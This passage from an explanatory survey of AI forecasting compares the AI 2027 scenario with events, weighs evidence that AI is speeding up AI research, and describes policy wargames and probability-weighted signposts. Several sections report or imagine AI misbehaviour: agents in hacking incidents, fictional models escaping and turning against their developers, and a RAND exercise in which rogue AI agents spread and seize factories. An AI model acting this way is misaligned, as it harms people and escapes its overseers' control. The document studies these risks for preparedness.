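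Second Thoughts called the overall figure of 65 percent flattering. By the team's own estimate, the speed-up of AI research had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level, and the overall figure relied mostly on benchmarks and data centres. A co-author replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which suggests that the systems are useful in practice. Revenue is fair evidence of usefulness, but a company can earn a lot from AI that does little to speed up research.

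The scenario's errors about 2025 benchmark scores were fairly typical of people who follow the field. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey on the developments most important to the scenario's view of AI. Respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by half.

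Events have also happened in a different order from the story. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an outside assessment, argues that AI systems have begun to misbehave well before reaching the capabilities they have when they misbehave in the story. In 2026 autonomous agents were involved in several serious hacking incidents. In the story, Agent-2 is only capable of breaking out in January 2027, and nobody finds an AI deliberately working against its developer until that September. Public debate about slowing down also came earlier. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down, while OpenBrain's leaders first face the choice of whether to do so a year later, in private.

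### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The scenario's whole plot depends on research speeding up, and outsiders had little evidence about this until late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week investigation with access to the company's data and staff. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figures. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

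Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they exaggerated, the gap between that estimate and the 1.9-fold speedup in progress suggests that much faster work produces only somewhat faster progress, as the scenario assumes.

The evidence has gaps. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies go faster. The result also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

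In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared METR's result with the AI 2027 scenario. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario.

A simpler calculation gives a smaller lead. If algorithms account for half of all progress, a total speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast, since (2.4 + 1) / 2 = 1.7. The scenario passes this level around January 2027, so Anthropic would be a month or two ahead. Both calculations put Anthropic ahead of the scenario's schedule, after a year in which the speed-up of research had looked like one of the scenario's least accurate predictions.

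Google's evidence is less consistent. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains.

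Other Google leaders had already said similar things. According to *2027*, a newsletter post by therandomarchivist, co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Some of these statements may be about how often Google releases models, which can change without affecting the long-run growth of capability. Executives also have a commercial reason to tell investors that progress is accelerating. The October report deserves more weight on capability growth because it included measurements.

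Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario's curve. This is consistent with METR's finding, because people can save a lot of time by giving AI many short tasks and checking the results. But the scenario's next stage requires AI to run long projects alone. METR found that human researchers still directed the work at Anthropic, though it saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

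### The moving dates

The team has changed its forecasts several times. The dates in the table are not all directly comparable because the milestones differ. An "automated coder" exists when a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

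| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Eli Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
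| November 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The dates for the automated coder come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in January that news articles about the changes to their forecasts contained substantial errors (*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*).

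In August 2026 the team added a simpler way to estimate when coding will be automated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, uplift minus one would start at 0.2 and the date would move to spring 2029. If the current uplift were 2 but the doubling time were three and a half months, the date would be late 2027.

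These inputs are uncertain because much of the evidence comes from surveys of employees, who may overrate how much AI helps them. A METR experiment with programmers found uplifts of only about 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought its method underestimated the benefit.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts more than any earlier evidence had. Before it, even the most aggressive version of the team's model, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure, which were among the model's most extreme. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Such an unexpected result could also mean that the model is wrong, a possibility the team examined without reaching a firm conclusion.

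Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The whole team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Its members also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that the forecasts should have moved earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks some people are now overreacting, and that they should have learned much of this months ago from what the companies were saying. His caution seems right, since a forecast that moves by about three years in three months, mainly because of one heavily redacted report, could easily move again.

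### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published the best-known alternative view, the essay "AI as Normal Technology", in the same month as the scenario. They argue that a technology changes society only when people put it to use, which usually takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working methods around them. Hospitals, courts and power companies also have good reasons to adopt technology slowly, because mistakes there have serious consequences.

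The scenario already includes some slow adoption. In its account of late 2026, the American military wants OpenBrain's help, but procurement rules hold it back. The important changes happen inside one company, which can give a new model to its own researchers the day it is ready, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay those changes much. Sarma and colleagues likewise treat the speed of diffusion and the speed of capability gains as separate sources of disagreement.

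METR's findings support the scenario on this point, since they show an acceleration inside one company, but they provide little evidence about what follows. In both endings, AI transforms the physical economy within a few years, which means new factories, power plants and robots as well as better software. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies much more strongly to these physical changes. A reader could accept the scenario's account of research in 2027 and still expect the wider changes to take far longer.

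In late 2025 the two groups published a joint article on views they shared, including that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became much more general and capable. Much of their disagreement is about whether, and how soon, AI will reach that point.

### One vivid path

A single detailed story can make readers too confident in it, partly because of the conjunction fallacy. No published experiment seems to have measured this effect for AI 2027, but many readers plainly took its title as a prediction. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical LessWrong post, includes an imagined scene of its writer gloating at Christmas 2027. A co-author of the scenario replied that the whole team also expected the main milestones later than 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note near the top of the website saying that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its median estimates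 were later.

A second story with a slower takeoff would have made this clearer than a note. The two endings don't make it clear, because they differ mainly in whether people keep control of AI and hardly at all in how fast it advances up to October 2027. The team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, which might have produced a slower one, but a reader who sees only the website still gets a single timetable.

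Lifland defends the scenario's detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but that working out a specific story is useful even when the story is unlikely. The team found that its method forced it to think through steps it might otherwise have skipped. For example, stealing Agent-2 means copying a multi-terabyte file out of a guarded data centre, so the team had to estimate how many servers the spies would need and how long the transfer would take.

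The scenario's detail also makes its mistakes easier to see. Anyone can check that China had not begun to nationalise its AI research by August 2026, whereas a warning that "competition with China may intensify" would be almost impossible to prove wrong. Critics can also name the exact step they reject, such as the jump from a fourfold to a fiftyfold speed-up between March and September 2027. titotal could find faults in the timelines model only because the team had published it.

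Checking the scenario against events works best for its early part. AI 2027 bases 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, but says AI could plausibly advance up to five times faster or slower in 2027 than it describes. By October 2027, it compares forecasting to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. An accurate account of 2026 would therefore be good evidence about the trends but weak evidence about whether the scenario's Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

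### Reception

The scenario quickly found a large audience. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it. A newspaper column, which The Star ran in Malaysia as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), covered the scenario in the week of its release. Less than two weeks later, Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed it in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), an episode of a podcast about law and national security.

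Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but there is no public record of it changing American policy. The team later published its own recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A* and now calls for companies to pause or slow the most advanced development and for governments to negotiate an international agreement.

In a RAND report that Kokotajlo and Narayanan both commented on, Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI forecasting models as rigorously as experts test climate and economic models. The best-known outside test of AI 2027's timelines model came from a pseudonymous blogger.

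## Role-playing games about an AI race

A written scenario fixes in advance what everyone will do. In AI 2027, for example, Chinese spies steal an American model in February 2027. An official who wonders whether better security would have stopped them cannot learn from the story what they would have tried next. In a role-playing game, the official could tighten security, and someone playing China could respond. AI 2027 drew on such games, and other groups have made them their main method.

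These games come from wargames, which began in Prussia in the late 18th century as a way to teach officers strategy. RAND, where Kahn wrote his early scenarios, was running political versions in the 1950s. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) argues that the method suits AI because the outcome depends on powerful actors with conflicting goals, nobody has a full list of what they could do, and the changes may be too large to extrapolate from the past.

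Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict helps people predict it. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong described nine real conflicts and asked people what the parties had decided. People who tried to imagine themselves in each party's position were right about a third of the time, little better than the 28 percent expected from guessing. When groups of students played the parties and dealt with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60 percent of the time. However, the students chose from a short list of possible decisions, and there is no such list for an AI race.

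### How Intelligence Rising works

The best-documented game about AI is Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had the idea after a three-person role-play at Oxford in 2017 that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". In the early versions, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, reports that somebody had built AGI, and China about to send 10,000 people to live on Mars.

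Games this varied are hard to compare, so the designers added fixed roles and rules. The version Avin and colleagues described in 2020 had eight players: the president and the defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of AI at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and at Tencent. By 2025, a game typically had four teams, including companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and took four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The designers tried a much shorter version, but it did not work.

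Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, choose private and public actions, then hear from the facilitator how the world has changed. Each team has a limited amount of "talent", meaning AI researchers, to divide between projects. Research follows a technology tree, in which a team must complete earlier technologies before starting later ones. The team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project.

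Suppose the American and Chinese presidents agree that their companies will share all safety research, and Alphabet publicly supports the deal. Alphabet then privately divides four units of talent between safety research and a powerful new AI agent. Under a rule invented for this example, each unit assigned to a project gives it one die, and the project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. Four units give a 52 percent chance of building the agent (1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.52), while two give 31 percent. Alphabet puts all four into the agent and succeeds, and the facilitator tells only the Alphabet team. The Chinese players hear that Alphabet has published no safety results. They don't know whether its researchers were unlucky or never tried, and must decide whether to wait, spy or speed up their own research.

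The facilitator also judges actions that the rules do not cover, such as a naval blockade, and tracks "world chaos", a single measure of global instability. In the free-form games, the designers told players to be realistic but not too cautious. About one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought only 10 percent likely to happen. This adds the kind of surprise that the AI 2027 team's step-by-step method tended to leave out.

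A game usually continues until somebody develops "radically transformative AI", which CSER defines as AI that could change most of society in practically irreversible ways. The players then roll dice to find out whether the new system is safe, with better odds if they have done enough safety research. Afterwards the facilitator reveals what had happened in secret, and the players can object to anything they found unrealistic.

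### Patterns from 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The review appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2025 as *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. CSER reports that players have included several cohorts of AI doctoral students and people at leading AI laboratories. The game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell players that they are there because of their background in developing or regulating AI.

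The researchers drew on the game facilitators' experience and grouped the recurring patterns into twelve clusters. The companies generally ended up in a race. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could overturn a rival's lead by stealing or sabotaging its work.

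Avin and colleagues had already reported some of these patterns in 2020. In almost all their games, players spent as much as they could on more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. Cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good outcome, and it was easier to achieve when it began early or when players saw a common threat, such as an unsafe system close to completion.

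Facilitators see many games and can notice patterns that a single group of players would miss. But they also help decide what happens, and they probably remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than one that ended in a dull compromise. Independent observers who recorded every agreement and broken promise would show more reliably how often each pattern occurs.

### RAND's crisis exercises

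RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises each simulate a single crisis instead of a decade of competition. For two hours, 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported 52 runs across nine scenarios within about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

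*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants have to recommend a response without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

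The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted an assertive response that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down computer networks. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. They also realised they did not know which systems the government could shut down, or how to communicate with an AI whose motives were unknown.

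In another scenario, participants disagreed because they held different beliefs about the technology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then announces that it already has AGI and asks for government support. Participants who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move aggressively, even if this made a crisis with China more dangerous. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

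The most recent of these reports, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them.

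These exercises lack the main advantage of a game like Intelligence Rising, because nobody plays China or the AI. The second turn also follows a prepared script, so even an excellent response in the first turn cannot prevent the next disaster. This makes them closer to written scenarios with a well-organised discussion. They are adequate for RAND's purpose, which Girven describes as preparedness and not prediction, because a committee does not need anyone to play the AI to discover that it has no plan for shutting down robots.

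Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, also held a full-day exercise on advanced AI scenarios in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare immediately for the most challenging futures, but calls its findings preliminary.

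### How far the results can be trusted

A single game can reveal a flaw in a plan. In an online game of Intelligence Rising, the American and Chinese teams spent several turns negotiating a halt to most research on more capable AI before realising that companies outside the agreement would carry on. Meanwhile, China built a large lead in cyber weapons. The American team let Alphabet break the agreement to catch up, but Alphabet went further and started building AGI. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the agreement collapsed.

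Real negotiators could also leave an important company out of a treaty, and a real government could permit a small violation and lose control of it. But other events in the game resulted from its rules. By their own accounts, Alphabet's player announced the AGI project openly partly because the rules for secret actions were confusing, and the American team could not restrain the company because it had used up its actions for that turn. Anyone drawing lessons from a game has to separate realistic mistakes from effects of the rules, which is difficult without a detailed record of what the players were thinking.

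The final outcomes are even weaker evidence about the real world, because they depend on odds the designers chose. Suppose transformative AI has a 40 percent chance of being safe if the players neglected safety research and an 80 percent chance if they did not. If they neglect it in half the games, 60 percent of games will end safely. If the designers lower the two chances to 10 and 50 percent, only 30 percent of games will end safely, even though the players behave the same way.

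The rules can also encourage players to race. When talent is scarce, assigning a researcher to safety leaves one fewer to work on the next breakthrough, as in the example of Alphabet's four units. In reality, research that makes a model more reliable may also help a company sell it. One player in the online game complained that a single team could win or everyone could lose, but the teams could not all win together. Designers could test how much the rules matter by changing one at a time. If players still raced when a shared victory was possible and safety research brought in revenue, their behavior would be much stronger evidence of how people act outside the game.

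RAND's scenarios raise a similar problem. Participants in *Robot Insurgency* concluded that the government needs to identify an attacker quickly, but the scenario had deliberately hidden the attacker's identity. A more informative result is that their preferred responses to China and to a rogue AI were hard to combine.

Most players are also not the people who would make these decisions. Avin and colleagues found that many had some idea of what an American president cares about but knew much less about running a technology company or an AI laboratory. RAND did better at recruiting people with relevant experience, but only 17 of the 50 participants in *Robot Insurgency* were current or former government officials, and 11 were in the same run. A real president would also have intelligence agencies, allies and an election to consider, and would have to live with the consequences of a war.

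Playing a role affects people's judgment. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made significantly different forecasts from the same data depending on the role they played. Players may therefore feel some of the pressures that push real leaders towards a race. They may also exaggerate these pressures, because a ruthless chief executive is easier and more fun to play than a cautious one.

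The share of the 43 games in which teams raced is not a reliable estimate of the probability of a real race. The games shared designers and many assumptions, and most of the players were already interested in AI. Running more games would give a more precise estimate of what such people do under these rules, but it would not make the rules more realistic.

The designers accept many of these criticisms. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the game assumes rapid AI progress, and they remind players of this in every debrief. They chose this assumption partly because nobody can convincingly play the politics of 2050 or 2100 and partly because leaders would need practice most if transformative AI arrived soon. The choice looks more reasonable in late 2026 than it did in 2020. The designers also concede that the game concentrates on powerful people and neglects those with little influence over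 AI.

They defend the stranger endings by arguing that people often dismiss an event before it happens and accept it afterwards, as with the attack on Pearl Harbor. This is a good reason to explore unlikely futures, but it doesn't help in deciding which ones are worth preparing for. The quality of the discussion also varies between groups. Avin (2024) warns in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of methods, that role-play depends strongly on the facilitator's skill and the expertise available, and that gaps in a group's knowledge can derail the conversation.

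There is little evidence that the games change what players later think or do. CSER has surveyed players before and after games but does not seem to have published the results, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer only facilitators' impressions of how players' beliefs changed. Most players in 2020 were interested in playing again, which shows that they enjoyed the game but is not evidence that they learned anything true. RAND's reports list the plans and capabilities that participants wanted but do not identify any that the government has since developed. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he still hoped to bring Intelligence Rising to members of the Trump administration.

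A fair test of whether these games change officials' policy choices would randomly assign half of the officials to play and the other half to spend twenty minutes reading an account of someone else's game. Both groups would choose between policies, such as two versions of an AI treaty, before the exercise and again some months later. Reading might be just as effective, and it would save each official most of a working day.

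## Attaching probabilities and signposts to AI scenarios

An official who has read five scenarios will want to know which is most likely. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities to its five AI scenarios but decided against it. Planners in the intuitive-logics school usually make the same choice. Forecasters object that without probabilities, nobody can tell whether the scenarios were any good.

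### The case for and against numbers

The planners worry mainly that probabilities narrow attention. Managers who hear that three scenarios have chances of 70, 20 and 10 percent may plan only for the first. Leaders at Johnson Space Center made a similar mistake without any numbers when they dropped the commercial scenario as unrealistic. A probability can also look more reliable than it is, since there is no record of past transitions to advanced AI from which to calculate it. A detailed story has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, so a probability for the whole story would mean little.

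Planners can answer the last objection by giving probabilities to broad classes of futures, such as "AI can do most office work by 2030". The classes must not overlap and must cover every possible outcome, so that their probabilities add up to 100 percent. People easily break this rule, as Tetlock's experts did when the sum of their probabilities rose to 158 percent after a scenario exercise.

Forecasters also point out that planners cannot correct a scenario if they have no way to score it. All four of Schoemaker's biomedical scenarios partly came true, so planners learned little about their own judgment from the outcome. People also still assume probabilities when a scenario leaves them out. An official who makes no preparations for rapid AI progress is probably assuming that it is unlikely, but her colleagues cannot challenge that estimate if she never states it.

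According to *The Only Winning Move* (Mechanical Dolphin, 2020), an interview with Peter Scoblic, who studies how organisations think about the future, quantitative forecasters can believe that careful enough modelling will reveal the future, while scenario planners can talk as if nothing about it could be known. Rough numbers are often enough to avoid both errors. For instance, the fictional camera maker needed to know only whether phones had more than about a one in twelve chance of taking over.

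### Schoemaker and Tetlock's proposals

Schoemaker advised Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, and the two then wrote about its lessons for business. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) recommended that companies define each forecast precisely, set a deadline, state a numerical probability and score the result.

Their evidence came from a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which more than 25,000 people made over a million predictions. In the Good Judgment Project, untrained volunteers were 36 percent more accurate than random guessing. Training raised this to 41 percent and teamwork to 44 percent, while teams of the best forecasters reached 66 percent.

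Their advice that teams explore a question from several angles before settling on a number resembles scenario planning. Schoemaker had tested this on MBA students in Chicago, who estimated how many gold medals the United States would win at the next summer Olympics relative to another leading country. Some first listed reasons why the result might differ from past years, such as boycotts or better training. Their estimated ranges were significantly wider than the other students', often by more than half.

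Schoemaker and Tetlock's article does not explain how to give probabilities to a set of scenarios, and it is least useful for disruptive technology. They advised companies to concentrate on questions that are neither easy nor hopeless, and one of their examples of a hopeless question was when the next game-changing technology would come out of a Silicon Valley garage. In a later article, *Building a More Intelligent Enterprise* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2017), they proposed "prediction banks", records of people's predictions that a company can use to give more weight to those who are usually right. They mentioned scenario planning as a subject for training managers.

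### Question clusters

Scoblic and Tetlock connected the two methods more directly in a 2020 Foreign Affairs article. New America's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), a page about the article, quotes their aim of reconciling two approaches people often see as philosophical opposites. They suggested using scenarios to generate "question clusters", which Mechanical Dolphin describes as groups of testable hypotheses. Forecasters then give each question a probability, and the answers serve as signposts.

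Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. The slide deck *Strategic Foresight* (Treasurers Roundtable, 2021) gives "Will I fall in love?" as a question that fails and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" as one that passes.

A cluster for a scenario of rapid AI progress might contain these questions:

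- Will an AI system complete a software project that takes a professional two weeks, without human help, in a public test by the end of next year?
- Will the largest AI companies together spend at least 50 percent more on data centres next year than this year?
- Will at least one leading AI company let outside auditors confirm that AI has doubled the pace of its research?

No single answer would identify the scenario, because spending could also rise in a bubble that ends in a slump. A cluster of questions tests several parts of the scenario at once. But the questions that are easiest to score, such as those about benchmarks, may not be the most important, so planners have to avoid filling the cluster with them.

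### What one signpost can show

Suppose planners have three scenarios for AI over the next five years. They give fast progress a 20 percent chance, steady progress 50 percent and stalled progress 30 percent. Their signpost is the two-week software project from the first question. They make a conditional forecast of it for each scenario: a 60 percent chance if progress is fast, 20 percent if it is steady and 5 percent if it stalls.

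The overall chance of seeing the signpost is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.015 = 0.235.

If the signpost appears, each scenario's new probability is its share of this total. Fast progress rises to 0.12 / 0.235, or about 51 percent, while steady progress falls to 43 percent and stalled progress to 6 percent. Fast progress is only slightly more likely than not, even though the signpost is three times as likely in the fast scenario as in the steady one.

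If the deadline passes without the signpost appearing, the probabilities become about 10, 52 and 37 percent. Planners should work out both results in advance, because people notice events more readily than their absence. Experts also have to do more than they did for the strategic radar, because they must judge how likely a signal is in each scenario as well as whether it is relevant.

The calculation goes wrong if the true future is missing from the list. The list might omit, for example, an "uneven" future in which AI becomes superb at programming but remains poor at most other work. In this example, the signpost has a 90 percent chance of appearing in the uneven future. The table compares the original list with one that gives the uneven future a 10 percent chance and reduces the other probabilities in proportion.

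| Scenario | Chance of signpost | Original list, before | Original list, after | Longer list, before | Longer list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 20% | 51% | 18% | 36% |
| Steady | 20% | 50% | 43% | 45% | 30% |
| Stalled | 5% | 30% | 6% | 27% | 4% |
| Uneven | 90% | Not listed | Not listed | 10% | 30% |

Planners with the original list would mistake evidence of uneven progress for evidence of fast progress, and more evidence would make the mistake worse. After seeing a second, independent signpost with the same probabilities, they would be 78 percent sure of fast progress. Planners with the longer list would consider the uneven future most likely, at 49 percent.

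Adding a "something else" category helps only a little, because nobody can say how likely a signpost is in a future that nobody has described. A better check is how likely the observed events were across all the scenarios combined. If events keep occurring that were unlikely under every scenario, the planners probably need a new one.

The signposts also have to be independent. If a second programming test always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information, and the probability of fast progress should stay at 51 percent. Planners who count it as new evidence will wrongly raise that probability to 78 percent. This is a danger with AI because scores on many benchmarks rise together whenever a company releases a better model.

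### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Tetlock, has studied how to find signposts worth watching. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. In interviews of about an hour, each person gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would significantly change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

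Superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk of extinction. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", meaning how much a forecaster can expect the answer to change her mind. This depends on the chance of the event as well as its importance. The two-week software project has a 23.5 percent chance of raising the probability of fast progress by 31 points and a 76.5 percent chance of lowering it by about 10, an average change of about 15 points. An event that would raise the probability to 99 percent, but has only a 1 percent chance of happening, would change it by less than 2 points on average.

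McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, using ratings from eight superforecasters. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, theirs were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

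The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectively, would remove an average of 6.3 percent of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The second best, at 3.6 percent, was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms on a large scale by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year. The best of the popular questions scored under 0.3 percent. Even a well-chosen signpost would leave most of the uncertainty about extinction by 2100.

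The comparison somewhat favoured the new questions, because the interviewers had asked for events that would change people's minds about extinction, while users of the platforms often choose questions that interest them for other reasons. The sample was small, participants gave some of their forecasts in a minute or less, and the method took a lot of labour. Most importantly, the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and people may react differently when an event happens. The researchers hope to check this when the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

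The experts and superforecasters also appeared to value different signposts. Both groups wanted to know about concrete harm from AI, but the experts put more weight on whether researchers had aligned advanced systems. Most of the experts were already very worried about extinction, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study cannot show whether this difference comes from their expertise or their opinions.

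### Scenarios on forecasting platforms

In August 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a series of ten questions from the study. It includes the question about extinction, four of the most informative signposts and four "conditional pairs". For each pair, forecasters estimate how likely extinction is if a signpost occurs and if it does not. The series is open until 2100, and there are no results yet to judge the method by. Forecasters also have a poor incentive to answer the extinction question accurately, because nobody would be left to reward those who correctly predicted extinction.

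Metaculus had already tried a shorter format in 2023. Its *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes a two-day workshop in which professional forecasters and subject experts used scenario planning and forecasts to evaluate policies for reducing AI risk.

Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe a more complete procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint project of RAND and Metaculus. Planners write scenarios, break each into driving forces and observable signals, and turn the signals into forecasting questions, keeping those with the highest value of information. As forecasts come in, the planners add the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to the scenarios. When an answer surprises them, they recheck the assumptions behind the scenario. They then brief policymakers in time for the next round of planning.

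Attaching probabilities and signposts to scenarios closes a gap in ordinary scenario planning, where a finished set of stories often sits unchanged for years. Agachi and her co-authors call the approach exploratory. Researchers could test whether it helps by giving some teams scenarios alone and others scenarios with forecasts, then comparing how quickly each team changes a plan that is no longer working.

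### RAND's report on AGI forecasts

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues published RAND's fullest account of how governments should use AI forecasts. They disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text. The researchers supplied outlines, revised the drafts and checked every reference. They found that the models had sometimes invented papers or misattributed quotations.

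Some inconsistencies remain. According to the summary, a survey question was about machines that outperform humans at every task. A later chapter describes the same survey as asking about machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is a very different milestone. The original studies are therefore a safer source for figures where they are available.

The report's main idea is to use forecasts to structure scenarios. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three positions. "Scaling maximalists" expect larger versions of current systems to reach AGI by the early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas and expect it between the mid-2030s and sometime after 2050. "Economic skeptics" accept that the technology may advance quickly but expect the economy to take until the 2040s or later to change.

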